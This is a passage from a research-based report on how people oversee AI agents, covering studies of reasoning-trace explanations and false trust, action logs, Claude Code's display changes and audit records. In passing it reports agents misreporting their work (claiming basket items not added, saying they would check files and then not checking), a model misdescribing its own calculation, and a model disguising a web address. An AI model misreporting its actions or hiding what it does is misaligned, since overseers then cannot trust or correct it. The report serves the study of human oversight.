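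### Exam problems that most readers could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested traces on 125 high-school graduates. The maths, physics and chemistry problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

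The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full trace, a short summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A model wrote the one-sided argument afterwards, having been told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.

| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted (recall) | Correct judgements (accuracy) |
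|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 43.9% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so nobody did well. People shown the answer alone rejected about 47% of the wrong answers, compared with about 45% with the full trace, 48% with the summary, 42% with the argument for the answer, and 53% with arguments for and against. These figures are calculated from accuracy and recall, the share of right answers accepted. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected, so that share is twice the accuracy minus the recall. For the answer alone, this is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9.

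People judged answers equally accurately whether they read the full trace or the two-sided arguments. Those who read the trace accepted more of the right answers, while those who read the arguments rejected more of the wrong ones.

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for traces. A display that only persuades should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers also state that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but in their own table false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

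None of these differences is reliable. When the researchers counted rejections of wrong answers directly, they got 45.8% for the answer alone and 46.0% for the trace, which reverses the order of the two. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted also overlap heavily: 44% to 63% with the trace and 37% to 57% with both sides.

The researchers also compared each display with the two-sided arguments, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument (*p* = 0.017), and accuracy was lower with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). The difference in wrong answers accepted between the trace and the two-sided arguments could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.139). The paper reports twelve such tests of people's judgements, and neither of the two statistically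 significant results would survive a strict correction for multiple tests. It does not report a test of the trace against the answer alone.

An experiment with about 200 people in each group, instead of 25, could settle the matter. If each person judged four wrong answers, there would be about 800 such judgements per display, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in the share of wrong answers rejected.

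### Arguments for and against

The two-sided display is still the most interesting of the five, because it gives readers something to check that an argument for the answer would leave out. In the experiment, the model that wrote it was not told whether the answer was right. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed possible slips, such as getting the sign of one integral wrong. This shows readers where a mistake might be, and those who can do the integral can dismiss the objection.

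For the hotel claim, a case against payment might include "The airline may already have paid for the room." The handler could then ask the traveller or the airline. A trace or a list of sources might well omit this possibility.

People shown arguments for both sides also reject more right answers. By the paper's direct counts, they accepted 7.1 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than participants shown the trace, and 7.3 points fewer of the right ones. These differences roughly cancelled out in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, but real agents are seldom wrong that often. Suppose the insurance agent is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and handlers behave as the participants did. Replacing the trace with two-sided arguments would stop about 4 wrong recommendations and hold up about 69 right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did about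 twenty times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation is rough, because the differences may be partly chance and people probably behave differently when an AI is usually right. But it suggests reserving the two-sided format for decisions where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

### Readable formats and checkable ones

People find R1's raw reasoning traces hard to follow, so a company might make traces easier to read in the hope of getting the benefits of showing them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's traces scored 3.46 out of 5, summaries of those traces scored 4.54, and short traces that a program had built from the relevant facts scored 4.84. The participants did not have to decide whether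 an answer was right, so these scores don't show whether a more readable trace helps people judge one.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a more readable trace leads to better decisions. The redesigned trace divided the work into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, and could correct a faulty step to make the model redo the rest. Eighty people each judged two correct and two wrong answers to mathematical word problems. Some saw the redesigned traces and the others saw ordinary ones.

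People rated the redesigned traces as more useful and easier to use, but they judged the answers no more accurately. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary traces, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirteen of the 37 people who saw the redesigned traces correctly identified at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary ones. That gap could also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the redesign. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, because steps that make sense on their own have to repeat context. In a separate test of the same format, responses were about three times as long as ordinary ones.

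Lim and colleagues found that the gap between preference and performance can be large. They used GPT-5 to produce reasoning traces in six formats for arithmetic, factual and logic questions. They planted a single error in some traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked people to find the faulty step if there was one.

| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Sound traces wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
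|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The preference for plans is slight, at 13 of 50 people (26%) against 11 (22%). The false-alarm rates also rest on few judgements, because each person saw each format once in this task and some of those traces contained errors. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 judgements. The difference in locating errors is much larger. People found nearly all the errors in plain steps but little more than half of those in plans.

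More people chose the subproblem format than any other as the best for locating errors. They located most of the errors in that format, but they also raised the most false alarms. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions only for the subproblem and template formats. Even when a trace marked the move from planning to execution, about 40% of participants did not identify any shift in the reasoning. In every format, participants agreed only modestly on which step mattered most.

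The participants were volunteers from university classes, and the planted errors were ones a careful reader could find in the text. Real errors can be harder to find. For example, if the agent had misread the date on the hotel receipt, every later step in its trace might follow correctly from the wrong date, and the handler would have to open the receipt to notice the mistake.

### When checking costs less than redoing the work

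Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that fits many of these results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, often without realizing it. When checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people skip the check and accept the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

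In a simple model, a check is worth doing when *qL* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of a check that would catch the error. Suppose the insurance agent is wrong on 5% of small claims and each error costs €140. The expected loss is €7 per claim, which pays for 14 minutes of the handler's time at €30 an hour. Comparing the recommendation with the clause, the receipt and the airline record takes a minute or two, so it is worth doing. Working through several pages of trace might take 20 minutes, so a sensible handler would skip it.

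Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path led people to accept wrong suggestions less often on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but had no measurable effect on small and medium ones. Following a highlighted path through a large maze is far easier than searching for the exit, while in a small maze a person can do either at a glance. The researchers had expected an effect on the medium mazes too, so the theory only partly predicted how hard a task must be for the path to help.

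When the researchers gave the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of highlighting it, people accepted more wrong suggestions, about as many as with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but took more work to check. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw that version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts.

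These results come from explanations that researchers designed to always expose the AI's mistakes. Reasoning traces are not guaranteed to do this. If the agent never checks whether the airline has paid a refund, no line in its trace will show the omission.

Fok and Weld propose as a general rule that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They looked at 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, such as trivia questions and mazes. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score as with the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results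 were known.

Verification is valuable because it lets a person keep the AI's right answers and work only on the rest. If the AI gets a share *a* of problems right and a person working alone gets a share *h* right, perfect checking gives the pair an accuracy of *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, assuming the person does as well as usual on the problems the AI gets wrong. For someone who is right 80% of the time, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises accuracy to 82%. An AI that is also right 80% of the time raises it to 96%.

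Some answers are easy to confirm but hard to refute. One valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every route. Similarly, an insurance claims handler can confirm that clause 7 covers hotels by reading it. If the agent recommends refusing a claim because nothing in the policy covers it, quoting one clause proves little, and the handler may have to read the whole policy. Refusals are also the decisions that hurt travellers most, so the agent's account of them needs more work.

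Under this rule, an explanation can also be useful without being faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, it misdescribed its own calculation, but a reader could still use the explanation to confirm that the answer was 95. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do and help engineers fix it. A faithful explanation therefore matters less to a claims handler than to an engineer who has to predict the agent's next mistake.

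### Why fluent reasoning persuades

When checking an answer takes too much effort, people have to judge it by how convincing it looks. The exam experiment offers some evidence of this. Participants accepted more answers, and judged slightly less accurately, when they felt the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of answers to be correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 35.6% of answers to be correct, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

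The researchers suggest that traces persuade because they resemble an expert working through a problem. This can mislead partly because reasoning may be consistent throughout and still rest on an early mistake. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar weakness in small language models that grade other models' answers. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of the answers to a set of factual questions, though only 23.2% were right, and it accepted even more when it could also read the reasoning. Language models are not a substitute for human readers, but the result shows that persuasive reasoning can mislead a judge that does not get tired or bored.

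People get tired of reading traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who had to find errors in traces complained that the text was too long and repetitive, and they lost track when the model backtracked or corrected itself. Some looked for evidence outside the reasoning, as the handler does by opening the receipt. They searched the web or compared the trace with what they already knew.

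The concern is older than reasoning models. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that even explanations written by humans had this effect. In such studies, people also did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have without an AI.

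### Why some studies find benefits and others harm

Part of the conflict comes from how accurate the AI was. Fok and Weld describe a group of studies in which explanations improved people's performance, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anyone who accepted more of its answers would have scored better, and the person and the AI together never beat the AI alone. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to accept answers that were usually right. The exam experiment rules this out, since accepting every answer would have scored only 50%.

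The task explains more. The clearest benefits come from mazes and factual questions, where an explanation contains something a person can quickly confirm. For example, a person can confirm where Einstein was born by reading a highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But highlighting the words that led an AI to class a film review as positive doesn't show that the AI was right, because the rest of the review may be negative. Citations may work for the same reason. According to the exam researchers' survey of earlier work, a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

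Expertise affects how hard it is to check an AI's reasoning, since nobody can verify a step they do not understand. The exam results are suggestive but do not fit this neatly. Participants who reported knowing the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 63.6% with the full trace, so the trace may have distracted them. They had already given their own answer, so they had less need for an explanation. Among those who could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Some of these groups were very small. Experiments with professionals, such as clinicians and control-room operators, are better evidence about experts.

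Checking the reasoning does not easily explain the gain for people who could not solve the problems, because they presumably could not verify the traces either. They may have used cruder clues, such as false starts, which suggest that the problem was hard for the model and which a reader can notice without following the mathematics. If so, a summary that leaves out the false starts removes that clue. This could explain why people who saw summaries were less accurate than those who saw the full trace (56.2% compared with 60.4%), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

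Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they rely on the AI, for example by delaying its explanation. With cognitive forcing, people accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Two-sided arguments probably involve a similar trade-off, which a satisfaction survey would not detect.

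On balance, how easily people can check an answer explains the results better than how much reasoning they see. For the hotel claim, this favours links to the clause, the receipt and the airline record over a longer or better-written explanation. The insurer can test this by mixing old recommendations it knows are wrong into the handlers' work and counting how many right and wrong recommendations they accept with each display. About 100 wrong recommendations per display would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in how often handlers accept them.

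## What developers, operators and investigators need to see

A claims handler can judge the €140 recommendation from the clause, the receipt and the airline record without knowing much about how the agent produced it. The insurer's technical staff need to know more, because they have to keep the agent working properly on future claims. They use different parts of the agent's record for different jobs.

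An engineer testing the agent may have to interrupt it when it goes wrong. If the agent opens the car-insurance policy by mistake, for example, the engineer can stop it before it applies the wrong rules. The engineer only needs to see the document's name, as long as it appears within seconds.

Finding the cause of a failure requires more detail. Suppose the agent recommends paying €1,400 for a hotel room when the receipt says €140. The engineer compares what the receipt tool returned with what the model wrote next. If the tool returned €1,400, the tool misread the receipt, and new instructions for the model won't help. If the tool returned €140, the model introduced the error, and its reasoning trace may suggest how.

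Security staff check which files and data the agent accessed. If it opened another traveller's medical claim, they need to know which document it opened, when, and who had given it permission. The agent's reasons matter much less, because the insurer has a privacy problem whatever they were.

Reconstructing an incident, perhaps months later, is the largest job. If the agent wrongly refused dozens of claims in March, investigators need the whole sequence of events. They also need the model and instructions in use at the time, which the insurer may have replaced since.

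| Job | Records it needs most | Use of the reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt a wrong turn | Names of files, searches and commands, shown live | Can reveal a wrong assumption early |
| Find the cause of a failure | Tool inputs, results and errors; model version and instructions | A source of leads |
| Check access to files and data | Everything the agent opened or sent, with permissions | Little |
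| Reconstruct an incident | The complete log, including any sub-agents | Considerable, if investigators get the raw text |

### The file names that Claude Code stopped showing

Early in 2026, Anthropic changed the default progress display of its coding agent, Claude Code. Developers now saw a line such as "Read 4 files" instead of the name of each file the agent had read. The 27 January entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes how these collapsed lines change from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finishes, but it doesn't mention the missing names.

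Developers objected that a number was no use to them. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a chief technology officer said that files containing the word "payment" may belong to several unrelated parts of a large company's code, and that an agent headed for the wrong part at least once a day. The officer wanted to see the file names for the first three seconds and then turn to other work. Another developer had often noticed the agent reading unhelpful files, and had saved thousands of tokens by interrupting it and supplying the missing context.

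On 11 February, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave Anthropic's reasons for the new display. When Claude Code launched, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. It now often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days, so it made far more tool calls. Users had complained of too much output, and some terminals, the text windows in which Claude Code runs, display text slowly. The team wanted progressive disclosure, which means showing a short account first and letting the reader open more detail. It had tried the new display internally for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it.

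Cherny also admitted that the team had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". Anthropic first changed an existing setting, verbose mode, so that it mainly restored the file names, and moved the much longer output it used to show behind a keyboard shortcut. Several developers replied that they did not want verbose mode, apparently because they expected the old output, and Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. On 17 February, Anthropic also partly reversed the default, so that the name of the current file or search again appeared with the collapsed line, but only while the agent was working on it.

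Cherny had a good case for a shorter display, since an important line is hard to find among hundreds. But progressive disclosure works only if the summary gives readers a reason to open the full account. "Read 4 files" looks the same whether the agent is in the right part of the code or the wrong one, because it leaves out the file names, which developers could check fastest. Having to choose between a bare count and the full output is even worse for people who use a screen reader, because they hear the lines in order and can't skim.

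### Hiding the thinking text

Claude Code also stopped displaying the model's thinking by default. In April, Cherny said this changed only the display, not how the model reasoned. He said that most people didn't look at the thinking, and that leaving it out avoided the delay of producing summaries. Developers could turn the summaries back on with a setting.

Some developers had been using the text to supervise the agent. One noticed missing instructions by reading it. Another had seen the model write that it needed to look at several things and then not look at them. A third had programs that interrupted the agent when certain phrases appeared. Whenever the model called a fix "pragmatic", for example, a program sent it an instruction to make the correct fix instead.

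Other developers found Claude's written thinking a poor guide to its actions. One had often seen Claude write confused thinking and then take the right action. Interrupting Claude because of the text would have been a mistake in those cases. The name of a file the agent has opened, by contrast, shows something it actually did. Anthropic therefore had a better case for hiding the thinking than for hiding the file names, though developers who found the thinking useful had reason to want it back.

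Unease about the change reached the press in May. *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models* (Tangermann) retells a column by Olson (2026), *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*. Developers at Claude Code workshops in London worried about who would be accountable if such autonomous agents made serious mistakes, and some pointed out that the latest versions no longer displayed the model's reasoning. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, replied that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was poor communication rather than a lack of controls.

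Wu's answer addresses only part of the complaint. Good security controls limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't help a developer find out why it chose one approach over another. These conversations took place at a company event, so they show that some customers were uneasy but not how many.

### Developers check selectively

Wu once supervised the agent closely too. In a July conversation with the programmer Simon Willison, Wu recalled reading every permission prompt in the first version of Claude Code very carefully, often refusing permission, and asking whether the agent had checked a particular file.

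Few developers now seem to work this way. For *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 software professionals who had used coding agents for over a year. Most reviewed the work after the agent had finished, while others watched the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The interviewees doubted the agents' own summaries and preferred evidence of what the agents had done.

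Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report similar findings from interviews with another 17 developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. They also cite a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. The groups are small, but the findings agree and make sense given how much an agent produces.

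Random spot checks miss a lot. The median session in the SWE-chat collection had 59 actions. If one of them was harmful and a developer checked six at random, the developer would have about a 10% chance of finding it. Choosing actions by type works better. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the collection for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder with all its contents, and found 1,148 among 355,942 actions. That is about one for every five sessions, so a developer could easily read them all. But a search like this misses mistakes that look routine, such as uploading finished work to the wrong copy of a project.

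### A visual display against raw logs

A better display can make selective checking faster. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which draws an agent's action log as a flow chart. Each symbol is one action, failed actions are red, and clicking a symbol opens the full record.

The researchers tested VibeTrace on 20 people who had experience with coding agents. They took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each participant saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five in the ordinary text display of OpenCode, the coding agent it works with. Half of the questionnaires swapped which excerpts appeared in which display, so that easier excerpts would not favour either one.

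| | VibeTrace | OpenCode's text display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Average time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

People made 5 mistakes in 100 answers with one display and 24 in 100 with the other, and they took less than half the time with the more accurate display. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01 for accuracy and *p* < 0.001 for time). This is a much clearer benefit than Schröppel found from redesigning reasoning traces, which left people no better at judging answers. The contrast is probably due to the questions people were asked, since an action log shows which step failed, but a reasoning trace may not show whether an answer is right.

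The study is limited because the researchers wrote the questions for their own tool and nobody had to judge whether the finished code was correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite other experiments in which an interface designed to help people find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy. A team that adopts such a display should therefore test whether its engineers find more errors, as well as asking whether they feel better informed.

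An example from a separate trial of VibeTrace shows why a list of errors isn't enough. An agent was supposed to compare two designs for a chat application and present the results as a web page, but it never produced the page. The display marked three failures. The first occurred when a search service limited the agent's requests, and did no harm because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. It tried to save its notes with an overlong command, then called a file-writing tool it hadn't been given. The user learned the cause from the agent's closing summary, but could check it against the two failed calls.

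VibeTrace also lets people return to an earlier step and redirect the agent from there. Another participant disliked the style of the meal-suggestion website their agent had built, so they went back to the step just before building began and told the agent to ask about the design first. This kept the earlier work on the site's features, which restarting would have lost.

### What a usable log contains

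Yan and colleagues define each entry in a log as *e<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>i</sub>*, *o<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>*), where *a* is the action, *s* the state in which the agent took it, *o* the output, *t* the time and *r* the resulting state. Comparing *s* with *r* shows whether the action had its intended effect. An organisation that has to answer for its agent also needs the log to include the context around those actions.

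| What to record | Example from the insurance claim | What staff cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact model and how much effort it was set to use | Whether a change of model caused the problem |
| Instructions | The insurer's rules for the agent, as worded that day | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one |
| Inputs | The traveller's letter and receipt | Whether the same claim would go wrong again |
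| Tool calls | A request for the airline record, with the flight date | Whether the agent asked for the right thing |
| Results | The 18:40 cancellation, or an error message | Whether the agent had the facts |
| Approvals | The handler's approval of the payment | Who authorised it, or whether anyone did |
| Times | The start and end of each call | What the agent knew when it decided |
| Links between agents | The sub-agent that read the receipt, tied to the request that started it | Which agent made the mistake |

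OpenTelemetry, the current open standard for recording this, gives software from different suppliers a common format for reporting what it does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of the operation that started it. If a sub-agent misreads a receipt, an engineer can follow these identifiers back to the main agent's request and then to the claim. OpenTelemetry calls the linked set of spans a "trace", which is different from a reasoning trace.

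Claude Code can export its activity in this format. Since April 2026, it can also pick up an identifier from the program that launched it, so a company can connect the agent's work to the rest of its systems. Prompt text and tool results are sensitive, and Anthropic leaves such details out of these linked records unless the customer asks for them. This protects privacy, but an insurer that leaves them out might later find that the agent fetched an airline record and be unable to tell which date it contained. The insurer has to decide whether to keep these details before it knows which claims will go wrong. A sensible compromise is to record the content but store it separately, give only a few people access, and set a deletion date that respects any legal duty to keep it.

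Even a well-designed log can have gaps. Until a fix in February, Claude Code did not export its record of permission decisions when it ran without a person at the screen. Until April, it could fail to save part of a transcript without reporting the failure, for example when the disk was full. Until another fix that month, the transcript did not show the full text of commands that began with a comment, a line the computer ignores, so a harmless comment could hide what followed. A team that relies on a log should test it by running a known sequence of actions and checking that every one appears.

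A log should include the agent's mode and distinguish actions that a person approved from actions that needed no approval. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), on 4 November Claude Code began to record the user's answer when it asks to turn on add-ons that it has written itself. Five days later, Anthropic changed two of Claude Code's more automatic modes to turn on such add-ons without asking, so in those modes there is no answer to record.

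### Why investigators need raw traces

Investigating a model's behaviour is harder without the original reasoning. In spring 2026, customers complained that Claude Code's answers had got worse. One of them analysed stored sessions, apparently with Claude's help, and concluded that the model's "thinking depth" had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that when the display setting hid the thinking, the sessions saved on customers' computers did not contain it, which had probably affected the analysis.

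Cherny also described two changes that could have reduced reasoning. Since 9 February, the model had decided for itself how long to think, and on 3 March Anthropic had lowered the default effort. Only the first came early enough to explain a fall by late February. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic later traced the complaints to three changes in its products, and it had fixed the problems by 20 April. So the customers had noticed a real problem, but they depended on Anthropic to find the cause.

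The decisive evidence may well have been Anthropic's record of its own changes rather than the traces. But anyone with the raw traces could at least have measured how much the model was writing before and after each change, which customers couldn't do. A forum post from June, *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, warns customers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on their local files. They can record an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, but not its original reasoning.

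Most customers can manage without the full reasoning, because they mainly need to know whether a particular result is right. Safety teams need it because they want to know what the model might do next, including things nobody asked for. A summary could easily leave out an early sign, such as the remark about the network that Mythos 5 wrote before it disguised a web address.

The reasons for withholding traces from customers are also weaker for investigators. A company can give a few named people access to only the sessions under investigation, on secure computers and under a duty of confidentiality. This exposes far less personal data than showing traces to every customer, and gives competitors little to train a model on. Investigators can cope with harmful text that a company should keep from the public, and the company can keep investigators' reactions out of training.

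Raw traces can still mislead investigators, so they should treat a suspicious passage as a lead, look for the matching action in the log and, if possible, rerun the task with the suspected cause removed. An AI company that examines its own model controls both the evidence and the published account, so in a serious case someone outside the company should be able to read the same traces. The insurer can require in its contract that the AI company preserve the raw traces after an incident and give an independent investigator access to them.

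## What end users need to see while an agent works

The claims handler can redirect the insurance agent before it starts, step in while it works, or reject its recommendation at the end. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents at all three stages, setting limits and agreeing plans in advance, watching the work, and reviewing it afterwards. The handler needs different information at each stage because the possible actions differ.

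### Before work starts: the plan and its assumptions

Changing a plan is easier than undoing work. The plan for the hotel claim might take three lines: find the clause, read the receipt, check the flight. Before the agent starts, the handler could add a fourth line telling it to ask the airline about refunds.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people supervising agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but people with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

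People often trust an agent's plan even when it is flawed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and some neither. The plan was flawed in three of the tasks. Among people who saw those flawed plans but could not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task and group.

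In one of the three cases, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Nobody who had to use the original plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also made perfect plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, correct results fell from about 90% to about 80%.

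Approving individual actions helped most when the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly. In a task involving a trip to Japan, for example, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Its results were correct 3% to 6% of the time when it ran unsupervised and 22% to 23% of the time when people approved each action. Across all six tasks, however, neither helping with the plan nor approving actions reliably improved the results, and people who did both reported more mental strain.

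The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and current models would write far better plans, but people's willingness to trust a plausible plan may not have changed as much. A user who sees three sensible steps has no reason to suspect that a fourth is missing, so the plan should also state its assumptions, such as that nobody else has paid for the room.

### During the work: progress notes and requests for approval

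*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. It listed every action in text, with summaries and screenshots, and participants could watch the browser live. Because the agent was slow, they ran three tasks at once, as they said they would in practice.

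| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The participants found the action record wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. They also missed small errors that changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they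 happened to be watching at the right moment.

A progress note is most useful when it reports missing information, a new assumption or a change of plan. The insurance claim handler doesn't need to see "Reading the receipt", but "The airline's record has no refund information; continuing as if there was no refund" gives them a reason to step in. Participants also wanted the agent to mark what had changed when it revised a plan, and to ask its questions together so that it interrupted them only once. When it asked for approval, some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or refusing.

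Interrupting users to check an agent's work takes time, but so does fixing an early mistake found only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents, and seven of them disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants typically went back through the record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time for this cycle. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

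Checking an agent's work partway through a task reduces how much it has to repeat after an error. In a simplified example, a task has 30 steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If any error means repeating the whole task, the agent repeats about 14 steps on average. With a check after every ten steps, each block of ten has an 18% chance of containing an error, and the agent repeats only the blocks with errors, or about 5 steps on average. The two extra checks therefore avoid about 8 repeated steps, assuming that people spot every error and the second attempt succeeds. The hotel claim takes only three tool calls, so a check halfway through would be a nuisance, but a hospital claim with sixty documents could justify several.

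### Afterwards: evidence for the result

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of a finished task. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a paragraph explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, marked as met or not, followed by the assumptions the agent made. People judged whether each answer was right, and the full record was always available beside the summary.

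| Design | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart probably did worst on wrong answers because it led people to judge whether the agent's approach was reasonable. Often the approach was reasonable, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one step. Participants who accepted wrong answers frequently wrote that the process looked logical. The specification broke the answer into claims that people could check one at a time, and it could also show what the agent had failed to find. For the hotel claim, the flowchart step "read the receipt" looks sensible even if the agent misread the date, whereas the specification's statement "the receipt is for the night of the cancellation" prompts the handler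 to check the receipt.

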